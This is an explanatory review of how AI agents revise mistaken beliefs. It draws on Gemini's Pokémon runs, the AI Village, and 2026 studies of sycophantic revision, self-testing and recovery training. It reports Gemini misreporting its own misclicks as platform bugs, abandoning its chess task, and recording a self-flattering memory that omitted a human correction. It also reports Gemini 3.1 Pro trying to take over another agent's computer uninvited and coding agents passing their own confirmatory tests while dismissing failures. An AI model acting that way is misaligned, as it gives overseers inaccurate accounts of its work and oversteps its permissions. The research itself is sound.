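Most experiments on revision follow an agent for minutes or hours. Two public projects have run agents for hundreds of hours, long enough to see what happens to a mistaken belief after the messages that led to it are gone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon in one project, and it works on open-ended goals alongside other agents in the other, the AI Village.

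Neither project was set up to study how agents revise their beliefs. Each case is a single run with no comparison, and people wrote about it because it was striking. The cases illustrate how a wrong belief can last, but they don't show how often this happens and are weak evidence about its causes.

### How Gemini kept track of a long game

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at the role-playing game Pokémon Blue in March 2025. The player explores a region, trains creatures and fights a series of opponents. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says Gemini finished the game after 813 hours. Zhang was still building the harness during that run. A second run with the finished harness took 406.5 hours.

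Gemini's system prompt set the overall goal of beating the game, but Gemini had to work out itself what that required next, and it could get that wrong.

The game was too long to fit in the context. Roughly every 100 turns, the harness replaced the latest messages with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a list of goals. Three were ranked as primary, secondary and tertiary, and the rest covered things like exploration and contingency plans.

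Every 25 turns, a second instance of the model, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticised the play and tried to point out false beliefs. It also wrote a "walkthrough" suggesting what to do next. Zhang explains in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page about the project, that this advice came from the model's training data rather than a real guide and was often wrong.

### The search for Tea

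Partway through Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini mixed up the versions several times and spent many hours looking for Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

A belief like this is hard to disprove by playing, because an item that isn't in one building may be in the next. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that Tea exists and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of ten places. After searching five of them without success, it should still be 82% sure:

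0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

After nine failed searches, the probability falls to 47%. A long search can therefore be reasonable, but only if the agent remembers where it has looked. If its summary keeps the goal "find the Tea" but omits the failed searches, the agent goes back to being 90% sure each time.

Google uses "context poisoning" to mean that false information has got into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. When Gemini played Pokémon, this poisoning could take a very long time to undo, and it left Gemini pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. Gemini once proposed walking into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move. At other times, it let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back to a Pokémon Center, losing half its money, when it could have walked out.

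Guidance Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but Google lists it as one of the sources of these fixations. It read the same summaries and goals as the player, and it had presumably learned the same facts about the remakes. When two instances of one model both conclude that the guard wants Tea, the second adds little evidence. Shen and Yao similarly found that separate attempts often converge on the same wrong answer.

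Keeping every message might not have helped either. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it resembles the imitation that Gumaan and others measured in smaller models.

Gemini sometimes abandoned an approach that wasn't working. On a steep road, it got stuck on a tile it couldn't leave on foot because the harness pressed buttons too slowly. It tried various ways to escape for four hours before it thought of using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited.

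### What the developer changed

For the second run, the prompt told Gemini to act as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. Zhang also wiped Gemini's memory, but that alone might not have stopped the search for Tea, because the idea came from training and could have come up again.

Google judges that the prompt at least partly worked, since Gemini avoided several of the errors it had carried over from other games. But the prompt told Gemini to ignore everything it remembered about the game, most of which was probably right. This blunt instruction may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

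The second run took half as long, but the speedup can't be attributed to the prompt because Zhang had also switched to a newer version of the model, and the tools he had added during the first run were available from the start. He asks viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

### Trusting a tool that never ran

In later games, Zhang removed the helpers he had written and let Gemini write its own notes and tools. In a paper co-written with Zhang, Karten describes how this went wrong in Pokémon Yellow Legacy in August 2025. Gemini planned to use Fly to get to the Power Plant, which the move can't reach.

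Gemini had trouble with the menus, so it deleted an old tool and wrote a new one to choose a destination. It then added a rule to its permanent memory that it must use the new tool and "trust its output". To run the tool, it had to enter the word "tool" where it would normally list the buttons to press. It entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down without running the tool. Gemini recorded that the tool was working and had recommended Down, and it sent the same command 842 times.

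During this loop, Gemini completed a self-assessment with an entry on untested assumptions. It wrote that it was "mindful of confirmation bias" and that scrolling through the menu would test whether it could fly to the Power Plant. This was a fair test of one assumption, but Gemini never questioned its other assumption, that its tool was running. The reasoning models that Yang and colleagues studied also stopped to reconsider, but they checked a detail of the wrong problem.

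The loop ended after 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, when the cursor returned to Lavender Town, where it had started. Gemini concluded that it had seen every destination and that the Power Plant wasn't among them, so it left the menu and walked. Unlike the search for Tea, this search had a definite end, but Gemini should have reached it much sooner because the list has only about a dozen places. Either most of the presses had no effect or Gemini didn't notice earlier times when the cursor returned to the start.

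Gemini wrote most of its new tools within 50 to 200 turns of meeting an obstacle. After about 500 turns without progress, it stopped writing them and resorted to repetition. Agents may therefore be less likely to try something new after being stuck for a long time, when they have the most reason to.

### Later models playing Pokémon

Karten also compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, using the same harness. In one stage, a lighthouse, the player has to fall through a pit in the floor to make progress. Gemini 3 Pro first treated the pits as dangerous, but stepped into one after it had run out of safer ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro got caught in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge that follows. Both models seem to have started with a wrong belief, and the newer one gave it up sooner.

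Anthropic's models have played Pokémon Red in a similar project with a simpler harness. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an account by a regular viewer, Opus 4.5 noticed loops and broke out of them faster than earlier Claude models. It still spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around a gym in search of a way in. It correctly treated the move Cut as part of the solution, but tried to use it on the roof instead of on a nearby tree, which the player has to cut down.

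Claude left to do another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. The old attempts had presumably dropped out of its context by then, which may have helped, but it could also have approached from a better direction. On an earlier occasion, it walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then spotted the tree minutes later, after giving up on the path.

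The viewer thinks Claude depended heavily on its notes. With good notes it could repeat a route competently, but one wrong assumption in a note could hold it up for days. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* describes a better recovery. Opus 4.5 skipped an item it needed much later, then realised it had to go back and fetched it quickly. At 230,000 steps, it was stuck on the boulder puzzles near the end of the game.

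*On Getting Unstuck* reports that a Claude model has since finished Pokémon Red. Its writer asked Opus 4.7 what the earlier failures had in common, and Opus answered that Claude had written down false beliefs and then acted as though they were true. This is plausible, but Opus 4.7 can't remember what earlier models did, so its answer is an interpretation of other people's accounts.

### Misclicks in the AI Village

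In the AI Village, agents from several companies operate computers, share a chat and keep written memories from one day to the next. The organisers set broad goals and mostly leave the agents alone, and anyone can watch. By the time the organisers intervened in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had run for more than 1,427 hours.

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes how Gemini, which often misses the things it tries to click, attributed the results to bugs in the platform. It gave these supposed bugs elaborate names and once led the other agents in a week of debugging, during which they documented 26 of them. Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts with no role in the project, and they call their account far from rigorous.

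In one case, Gemini imagined a chat icon on the toolbar. When it tried to click the icon, the calculator opened. This was good evidence that it had clicked on the calculator, but Gemini recorded a "chat-to-calculator bug". An agent that expects bugs can count nearly any misclick as another bug, so its own mistakes make it more confident that the software is buggy.

The belief also changed what Gemini was trying to do. On the last day of a chess tournament, it asked the staff to fix "game-breaking bugs", and they told it to do its best with workarounds. It withdrew from its task of playing chess and took on the role of historian, documenting what had gone wrong as evidence against the platform.

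Gemini had some reason to suspect a fault, because the organisers had once repaired its computer after it published a "Plea for Help from a Trapped AI". But trying a click again would often have shown whether the fault was real.

### Two corrections and how the agents recorded them

Adam, the project's director, eventually told the agents that their problems were mostly user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and recorded it in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". It wrote that the bugs it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

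Gemini acknowledged the error and withdrew the conclusions that rested on it, but it went on reporting bugs. The parts of the entry that Kozobarich and Horwitz quote describe the correction as a momentous event and contain no instruction for handling the next misclick. A plainer note, such as "if the wrong thing opens, check where I clicked", might have been more useful.

Gemini 3 Pro responded differently when Adam said that Gemini models were "particularly prone to misinterpreting their mistakes this way". It asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. Asking for an independent test was sensible, though Kozobarich and Horwitz present it as a refusal to take Adam's word. The volunteer couldn't reproduce the bugs, and the evidence pointed to operator error.

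Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own rigorous testing, and did not mention Adam. The entry included the right conclusion about those bugs but omitted the warning that Gemini models tend to make this mistake. Once the original conversation was out of its context, the agent could not tell from its notes that someone had needed to correct it.

Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the belief in bugs also spread to the usually steadier Claude agents, which gradually accepted the Geminis' confident technical explanations and stopped attempting some tasks. At various times, agents believed that the staff were deceiving them, and once they convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months.

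The problem arose partly because the agents treated one another's reports as separate evidence. If four agents say a button is broken because they read it in Gemini's message, there is still only one observation, and Gemini may have misclicked. An agent that counts five observations will become far too confident that the button is broken.

We can't tell from the published reasoning whether Gemini believed in the bugs, because that reasoning seems to be a summary written by another model. In these summaries, Gemini sometimes treats a problem as a misclick while its chat messages and memory still blame the platform. Kozobarich and Horwitz wonder whether Gemini knew the truth and chose to report something else. The summarising model may instead have supplied the more sensible misclick explanation.

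### Nine minutes of persuasion

By 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had stopped blaming bugs for its problems and started blaming an enemy. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed to prove that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was working through the system. The organisers asked the other agents to use the chat to help it, and let them take over its computer if Gemini asked. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* gives a step-by-step account.

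Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to take over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without being asked. When Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to dismantle its own firewall, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised against it. Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini 2.5 Pro bluntly that the adversary wasn't real, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were all crowding Gemini 2.5 Pro and proposed that they wait.

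Gemini replied that it would prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall tool whose developers abandoned it in 2005. GPT-5.2 explained that this would be the wrong approach, and Opus 4.8 asked it not to. Gemini agreed that using the tool would be "unscientific". Once it stopped trying to change the firewall, it found that everything worked. The exchange took nine minutes.

Gemini may have changed its mind because of the arguments, because it was outnumbered, or because it saw the computer working. Seeing the computer work would be the best reason, but all three happened together, and a model that gives in to a crowd would have done the same. The belief in bugs had also spread earlier, which suggests that agents in the Village can talk one another into mistakes too.

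The correction was still in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini also went back to working on the organisers' goals, but it again explained its failures as bugs. AI Village wrote, "Instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug." Gemini was no better at the goals than before.

Gemini had given up the idea of an adversary but still looked for a cause outside itself, and it had returned to an explanation it had already recorded as a misinterpretation. The intervention hadn't made it better at clicking, and it kept getting the same puzzling results, which the note about the adversary didn't explain.

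### How a note outlives its evidence

A note can make a guess look like a fact, as in the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined, and it can stay in memory for days after the conversation it came from is gone. If the note reads "the guard wants Tea", the agent can make plans based on it. The next summary will include those plans, which makes the guess look better established than it is.

Correcting one note may not be enough if the belief is recorded in several places. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes regularly and has a 10% chance each time of correcting a given false entry. A single entry has a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. If the same belief appears in the goal list, the summary and a critic's advice, and the agent restores any missing copy from the others, it has to correct all three in the same rewrite. That has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the corrections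 are independent, so the belief has a 99% chance of surviving ten rewrites. These numbers are invented, but they show why context poisoning can take so long to undo.

Developers can make the notes easier to check. One aid that helped Claude finish Pokémon Red was a tool for saving screenshots, which let it look again at what it had seen instead of relying on its description. According to *Beyond Memory* (2026), asking an agent to write down its beliefs isn't enough by itself. The paper calls the resulting failure "belief trapping" and reports better results on four benchmarks when the harness also checks the beliefs for consistency. Such a check would probably have caught the contradiction in Gemini's memory between the claim that the platform was broken and the record of its own mistakes. It might not have caught the Tea, because a goal list, a summary and a critic that all make the same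 mistake are consistent with each other.

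## Testing whether a revision was justified

A count of changed answers would include Gemini giving up its belief in a hostile adversary, whatever the reason for the change. It would also favour agents that give in easily, because an agent that yields to every objection abandons all its wrong framings as well as its right ones.

### Two agents and 100 runs

Suppose a compliant agent and a cautious agent each work on 100 tasks and meet an objection in every run. Each has the wrong framing in 40 runs and the right one in 60.

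| | Compliant agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong framings revised | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Right framings revised | 20 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Total revisions | 50 | 22 |
| Runs that end correctly | 70 | 78 |

The last row assumes that revising a wrong framing always succeeds and revising a right one always fails. The compliant agent then succeeds in 70 runs, 30 where it corrected a wrong framing and 40 where it left a right one alone. The cautious agent succeeds in 78 (20 + 58), although it revises less than half as often. An agent that never revised would succeed in 60.

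The compliant agent would rank higher if the framing were wrong in more than about 55% of the runs. In a test like Tsui's, where every item contains an error, it would score 75% to the other agent's 50%.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, therefore scores two rates together. A false reversal is a case where mistaken criticism leads the agent to break something that worked, and a successful correction is a case where valid criticism leads it to fix something that didn't. Their combination is called balanced accuracy:

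balanced accuracy = [(1 − false reversal rate) + successful correction rate] / 2

The compliant agent scores (67% + 75%)/2 = 71% and the cautious one (97% + 50%)/2 = 73%. These scores don't depend on the mix of right and wrong framings. Bui also allows the two kinds of mistake to be weighted differently. In the 100 runs, the compliant agent misses 10 errors and breaks 20 good results, while the cautious one misses 20 and breaks 2. The compliant agent is the better choice if a missed error is more than 1.8 times as bad as a broken result.

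Real agents make both mistakes. When Bui wrongly criticised working code, the false reversal rate ranged from 8.9% for Gemini 4.0 Argon to 28.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A bare complaint lowered the agents' confidence equally in correct and incorrect work, so the drop in confidence didn't show which work was wrong. Telling them to be more stubborn reduced false reversals only by making them reject valid hints as well.

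### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

To judge whether a revision is justified, a researcher has to know which answer the evidence supports. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the evidence themselves so that they would know. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about data files that record how active each gene is in each cell. For each question, they made three versions of the data, with the evidence left intact, removed or reversed.

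One question is which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The original data support PECAM1. To withdraw the evidence, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file. To reverse it, they swapped PECAM1's values with those of another option, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7. They confirmed each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance, in this case how much more active each gene is in endothelial cells than in other cells.

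Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the deletion and wrote, "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. Across the 18 questions, three Claude models reported in 35% of runs that the withdrawn data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

Agents had to choose one of the listed answers, which encouraged them to keep the original answer after the evidence for it was withdrawn. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the original answer received less than half as much credit after a withdrawal. Reversing the evidence is a fairer test because the data then support one of the options. The Claude models followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

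Keeping the old answer can be reasonable. PECAM1 is a well-known marker, so a biologist who saw PAX7 in its place might suspect a labelling mistake. But a careful biologist would mention the conflict, and in most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agents didn't. The agents could analyse the data well enough. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents' knowledge of the genes had probably been overriding the data, much as Gemini's knowledge of the Pokémon remakes kept it looking for Tea.

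Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. The Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but they gave a correct answer, reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal in only 41% of cases. Researchers who edit the evidence also have to edit the answer key, because the benchmark still counted PECAM1 as correct after the swap and gave a score of zero to any agent that followed the new evidence.

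Each version of the data went to a different agent that hadn't seen the others, so no agent had an earlier answer to copy or defend. The experiment therefore tests whether an answer depends on the evidence, not whether an agent changes its mind partway through a task.

### Losing a reason but keeping the answer

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested revision within a single conversation. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and the user says that B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement about priority and asks again.

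B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the matched case, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. Withdrawing a reason for an answer does not show that the answer is wrong, so the model has to check what the remaining evidence supports.

The ten open models all answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. A model could produce this pattern by ruling out B and choosing the better of the other two, and some of the models' written explanations seem to reason this way. Qwen3-14B would have looked perfect on a test with only the cases where the answer should change, because it got 100% of them right, but it was right in only 17.1% of the cases where the answer should stay the same.

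Letting the models write a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. The imbalance also appeared in two tests of logical reasoning, but not in a test that required models to track a changing situation, where they did somewhat better when the answer should stay the same.

These models dropped correct answers they had just given, which is the opposite of what we would expect from consistency pressure. They were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may do better. The design would still be useful for testing stronger models, because a model can't score well on both kinds of case by always repeating its first answer or always changing it.

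### Evidence or conversational pressure

A model can also change its view without new evidence, because the conversation favours a different one. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to separate this from evidence-based change in *BeliefShift*. They wrote or generated 2,400 histories of a user talking to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions, on subjects such as health and politics. In some sessions, the user changes their mind after seeing new evidence, while in others the conversation pushes towards a different view without any. After each session, the model being tested estimates what the user believes.

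The main comparison is a subtraction:

evidence sensitivity = (share of evidence sessions in which the estimate moves) − (share of no-evidence sessions in which it moves)

A model scores 1 if it updates only when there is evidence, and below 0 if it responds more to pressure than to evidence. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19.

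Both update rates need reporting, because the difference between the rates can be the same for models that behave very differently. A model that updates in 90% of evidence sessions and 60% of the others has a difference of 30 percentage points, as does one that updates in 40% and 10%. The difference is 42 points for the imaginary compliant agent and 47 for the imaginary cautious one. This measure gives the same information as balanced accuracy, on another scale.

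Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which GPT-4o was best at following real changes of mind and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at resisting drift. The evidence for Claude's advantage is doubtful. Their drift score compares the direction of change in the model's estimate with the direction of change in the user's belief, but in these sessions the user's belief is supposed to stay the same. If it does, the formula gives a nearly perfect score whatever the model does.

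The test also measures the model's view of the user's beliefs, not its framing of a task. The design could carry over to agents, since they often have to track what a user wants, but the scores don't measure how often agents make justified revisions.

### Checks that repeat the misreading

Outside an experiment, the right answer may be unknown, and agents often write their own tests. An assistant that thinks its memo is for the board might check whether the memo would suit a board. The memo will pass that test no matter who it is really for, so the result isn't evidence for either framing.

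*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the tests that coding agents run on their own work can be trusted. Ten agents each built 73 software features in two to ten stages, extending their own earlier code each time. The agents could write and run any tests they liked, but hidden tests determined whether each stage had succeeded. In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran had passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages.

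In 239 stages, the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests covered every stated requirement and passed, and no failure in the stage just before could explain it. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. In a closer look at 60 stages, 34 of the expectations that the code failed to meet were explicit in the specification, and the agents had tested the right requirements but expected the wrong results.

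In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with an agent's own test failing, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes or older than them. Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the changes caused the failure, but agents had done this first in only 23 of the 321.

The tests an agent writes for its own work may never exercise the part that is wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this confirmatory self-testing and gives the example of a program that Qwen3.7 Plus wrote to check other agents' work. The program treated a missing optional setting as empty instead of using the documented default. Every valid solution that Qwen wrote to test the program supplied the setting, so the tests didn't reveal the mistake, and more tests of the same sort wouldn't have either. A test can also be too loose to catch an error. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*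 (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to simulate how a solid object moves under a load. Its test allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a simulation in which nothing moved would have passed. Luna's solution failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found that a failed self-check is much more reliable than a passed one. They took the first complete solution from each run of ten agents on command-line tasks, scored it with the official test, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The solution was wrong 92.7% of the time when the agent's check found an error, but right only 51.5% of the time when it found none. The second figure is low partly because the reported rates imply that only about 31% of first solutions were right, so passing the check did raise the chance of success.

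### Users who always correct the agent

An agent may seem good at revision because someone else notices its mistakes. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that a simulated user can be much better at catching mistakes than a real one. Huang took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, then had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message. These are the shares of replies that disputed the assistant's position when another model judged that position wrong.

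| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly challenged the user | 24% | 49% |
| Wrongly endorsed the user's claim | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user, which was supposed to hold the same view, objected that the argument was wrong. An agent that shared a user's misconception would therefore get a correction from this simulated user that it couldn't get from a real one.

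The exact gap between the simulated user and real users is uncertain. The judge that labelled positions as wrong came from the same family of models as the simulated user, so the two may tend to agree. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, the simulated user still disputed wrong positions nearly twice as often as real users did. The figures also leave out real users who gave up and left.

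Simulated users may do part of the agent's work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", but the simulated user in a replay named the faulty calls and the file they were in. Simulated users can also give too little help. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) lists cases in which the simulated user let a coding agent continue where the real user had stepped in to correct it.

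One remedy is to vary how much the user says about a failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of help when an agent fails a stage of a software feature. The user can explain how to fix it, point out what doesn't work, say only that the stage failed, or say nothing and make the next request. Earlier internal tests at Tencent, where most of the researchers work, covered only the levels at which the user reports the failure. *FeatureArc* tests agents with a user who says nothing, and they didn't notice the earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. The study didn't run the same tasks at the other levels, so we don't know how much telling the agents about the failure would have helped.

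In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated users who make agents fail without making the task impossible. Some of these users gave little information, made one request at a time or left assumptions uncorrected. Across 28 combinations of agent and subject, success fell by a median of 22.9 percentage points. This drop is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would cause, and it depends on which model plays the user. For GPT-5.4 on telephone-support tasks, it shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5 when other models played the same user.

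Researchers can also measure the user's contribution directly. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports how much correction each coding agent needed, separately from whether it succeeded, and gives explicit corrections more weight than hints. This distinguishes an agent that succeeds after five corrections from one that finds its own mistakes.

### What a good test needs

In the example of the memo for "tomorrow's review", the test needs a known wrong framing, so researchers first confirm that the assistant is writing for the board when the user wants a memo for an engineering postmortem. They can plant this framing or wait for the assistant to adopt it. Using both methods is better because models may recover from planted and natural errors at different rates. *ParaRecover* (2026) uses both in its test of agents that use several tools at once.

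The test also needs a matched case in which the board framing is right. There, the assistant should find something that looks equally important but doesn't change the answer, such as a log file that would be in the folder whether or not that framing was right. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses similar pairs, which differ only in whether an edit to the agent's last observation matters to its decision. For logic problems, *DeltaLogic* (2026) also requires a model to change every conclusion the edit affects and leave the others alone.

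Researchers have to control when the assistant finds the evidence. If it finds an outage log before it starts writing, the test measures whether it can change its mind. If it finds the log after three drafts, the test also measures whether it can undo its work. *ParaRecover* separates mistakes made in the previous round from those that have already affected several rounds.

Finally, the test needs separate scores for each part of revision.

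| Score | What the researchers look for |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The assistant mentions the conflict, asks who the memo is for, or looks for more evidence |
| Abandoning | Its next edits no longer assume that the readers are board members |
| Rebuilding | The finished memo suits engineers, contains no residue and keeps the facts that were right |

Agents sometimes change their approach without saying so, so the scores have to cover what agents do as well as what they say. The researchers should also check that an agent wrote the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the harness had then issued an answer that no agent had produced.

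Scoring detection and repair separately can reveal very different weaknesses. The *FeatureArc* agents noticed only about 5% of their earlier failures, but they repaired 34 of the 50 they noticed. The command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied were checking work they had just finished. They detected 61.4% of their wrong solutions but repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected.

Repair rates that low would change the result of the 100 runs. If only 49.4% of the revisions of a wrong framing succeeded, the cautious agent would finish with about 68 correct runs and the compliant agent with about 55. The compliant agent would get 60 if it never revised.

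## Training models to turn back

Agents may be poor at repairing errors partly because they have had little practice. Developers often train models on examples of tasks done well, which leave out the situations that follow a mistake. Suppose an agent has to heat an egg in a simulated kitchen. Good demonstrations show it what to do when it is holding the egg, but not when it has picked up a tomato instead. Its training hasn't covered that situation, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Mistakes are hard to avoid in long tasks. An agent that goes wrong on 2% of its steps has about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 30 steps.

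Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, measured the effect in mazes. They first trained two small models to imitate 30,000 solutions from a maze-solving program, which they call distillation. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks itself and rewarded attempts become more likely. They measured the average probability that a model would undo its last move at 2,500 dead ends, where it could not reach the goal otherwise.

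| Model | After distillation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.5% | 16.9% |

The likely reason is that a model exploring a maze by itself reaches dead ends and earns a reward if it gets out. But Qwen3-8B still assigned zero probability to stepping back at 1,824 of the 2,500 dead ends, down from 2,422.

Reinforcement learning also narrowed the range of routes the models tried. Unaided, Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of mazes after distillation alone and 13.0% after distillation and reinforcement learning. But when Saha and colleagues blocked every move into a wall, the version with only distillation solved 62.6%, while the version that also had reinforcement learning solved 39.2%. A model that turns back needs other routes to try, just as an agent that drops one reading of its task needs other readings to consider.

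Models trained with reinforcement learning also recovered better than distilled ones in math. When the researchers inserted a step from an unrelated problem into a partial solution, the reinforcement-learning models reached the right answer more often, by 4 to 29 percentage points. The 29-point gap comes from comparing two separately trained models, so differences in their training data may explain part of it.

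### Dead ends and second attempts

An early approach was to keep the dead ends in the training examples. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained small models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model learned from full records of a search, including wrong turns and backtracking, and another learned only from the winning steps. The model trained on full searches solved about half of new problems, while the other solved about a quarter.

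SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, applies reinforcement learning to second attempts. The model answers a question, is told to look for errors, and answers again. The model could earn a high reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, without learning to correct anything. To prevent this, SCoRe first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. It then adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

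Before training with SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on a math test at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. After training, it scored 60.0% and then 64.4%. The second attempt now improved the score mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

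### Learning from a wrong first half

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) make recovery examples from a model's own failures. The model attempts each of 3,000 math problems eight times. The researchers cut each failed attempt off halfway, have the model continue from there five times, and keep the continuations that reach the right answer.

If *x* is the problem, *y* is the first half of the failed attempt, and *z* is a successful continuation with tokens *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, the training loss is

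loss = −Σⱼ log *P*(*z*ⱼ | *x*, *y*, *z*₁, …, *z*ⱼ₋₁).

Training reduces the loss by making each token of the continuation more probable. The failed half is only input, so training doesn't teach the model to write it. In the snowball problem, the failed half might ignore the melting and arrive at three hours, and a successful continuation would correct this omission and change the answer to five. From this example, the model would learn to write the correction after reading the mistake.

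In the paper's headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The same model trained on an equal number of fully correct solutions scored 34.7%, which is a fairer baseline. The competition has 30 problems, so the recovery examples added less than one correct answer per sitting. However, the advantage appeared on all seven tests at both model sizes that Chen, Gao and colleagues tried.

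The researchers didn't locate the error in each failed attempt, so some of the first halves may contain no mistake. In those cases the model learns only to finish a sound solution. The selection also leaves out the hardest errors, because an example exists only if the model recovered at least once in five tries.

The trained model also wrote "I was wrong" more often, 88 times on one set of problems compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions. This is weak evidence of better correction, because training can teach a model to say it was wrong without teaching it to fix the mistake. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses that start off-topic, admit the error and then answer correctly. The researchers tested the model while altering its internal activity to push it off topic. The more of these examples it had trained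 on, the more often it stopped and tried again, but its success rate didn't rise.

### Training the turns after a mistake

An agent's failure can often be traced to a single early action. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation, using a program that calculates the shortest path to finishing a task from any point. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it lengthens that path or makes the task impossible. Three Qwen3 models made at least one pivotal mistake in 155 of their 262 failed runs. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the models then spent an average of 18 to 21 more turns without recovering.

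Many of these runs were still easy to save. In the 72 failed runs where Qwen3-8B had made a pivotal mistake, the model succeeded 8% of the time when it replayed the rest. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right action for each of the next two turns raised it to 58%.

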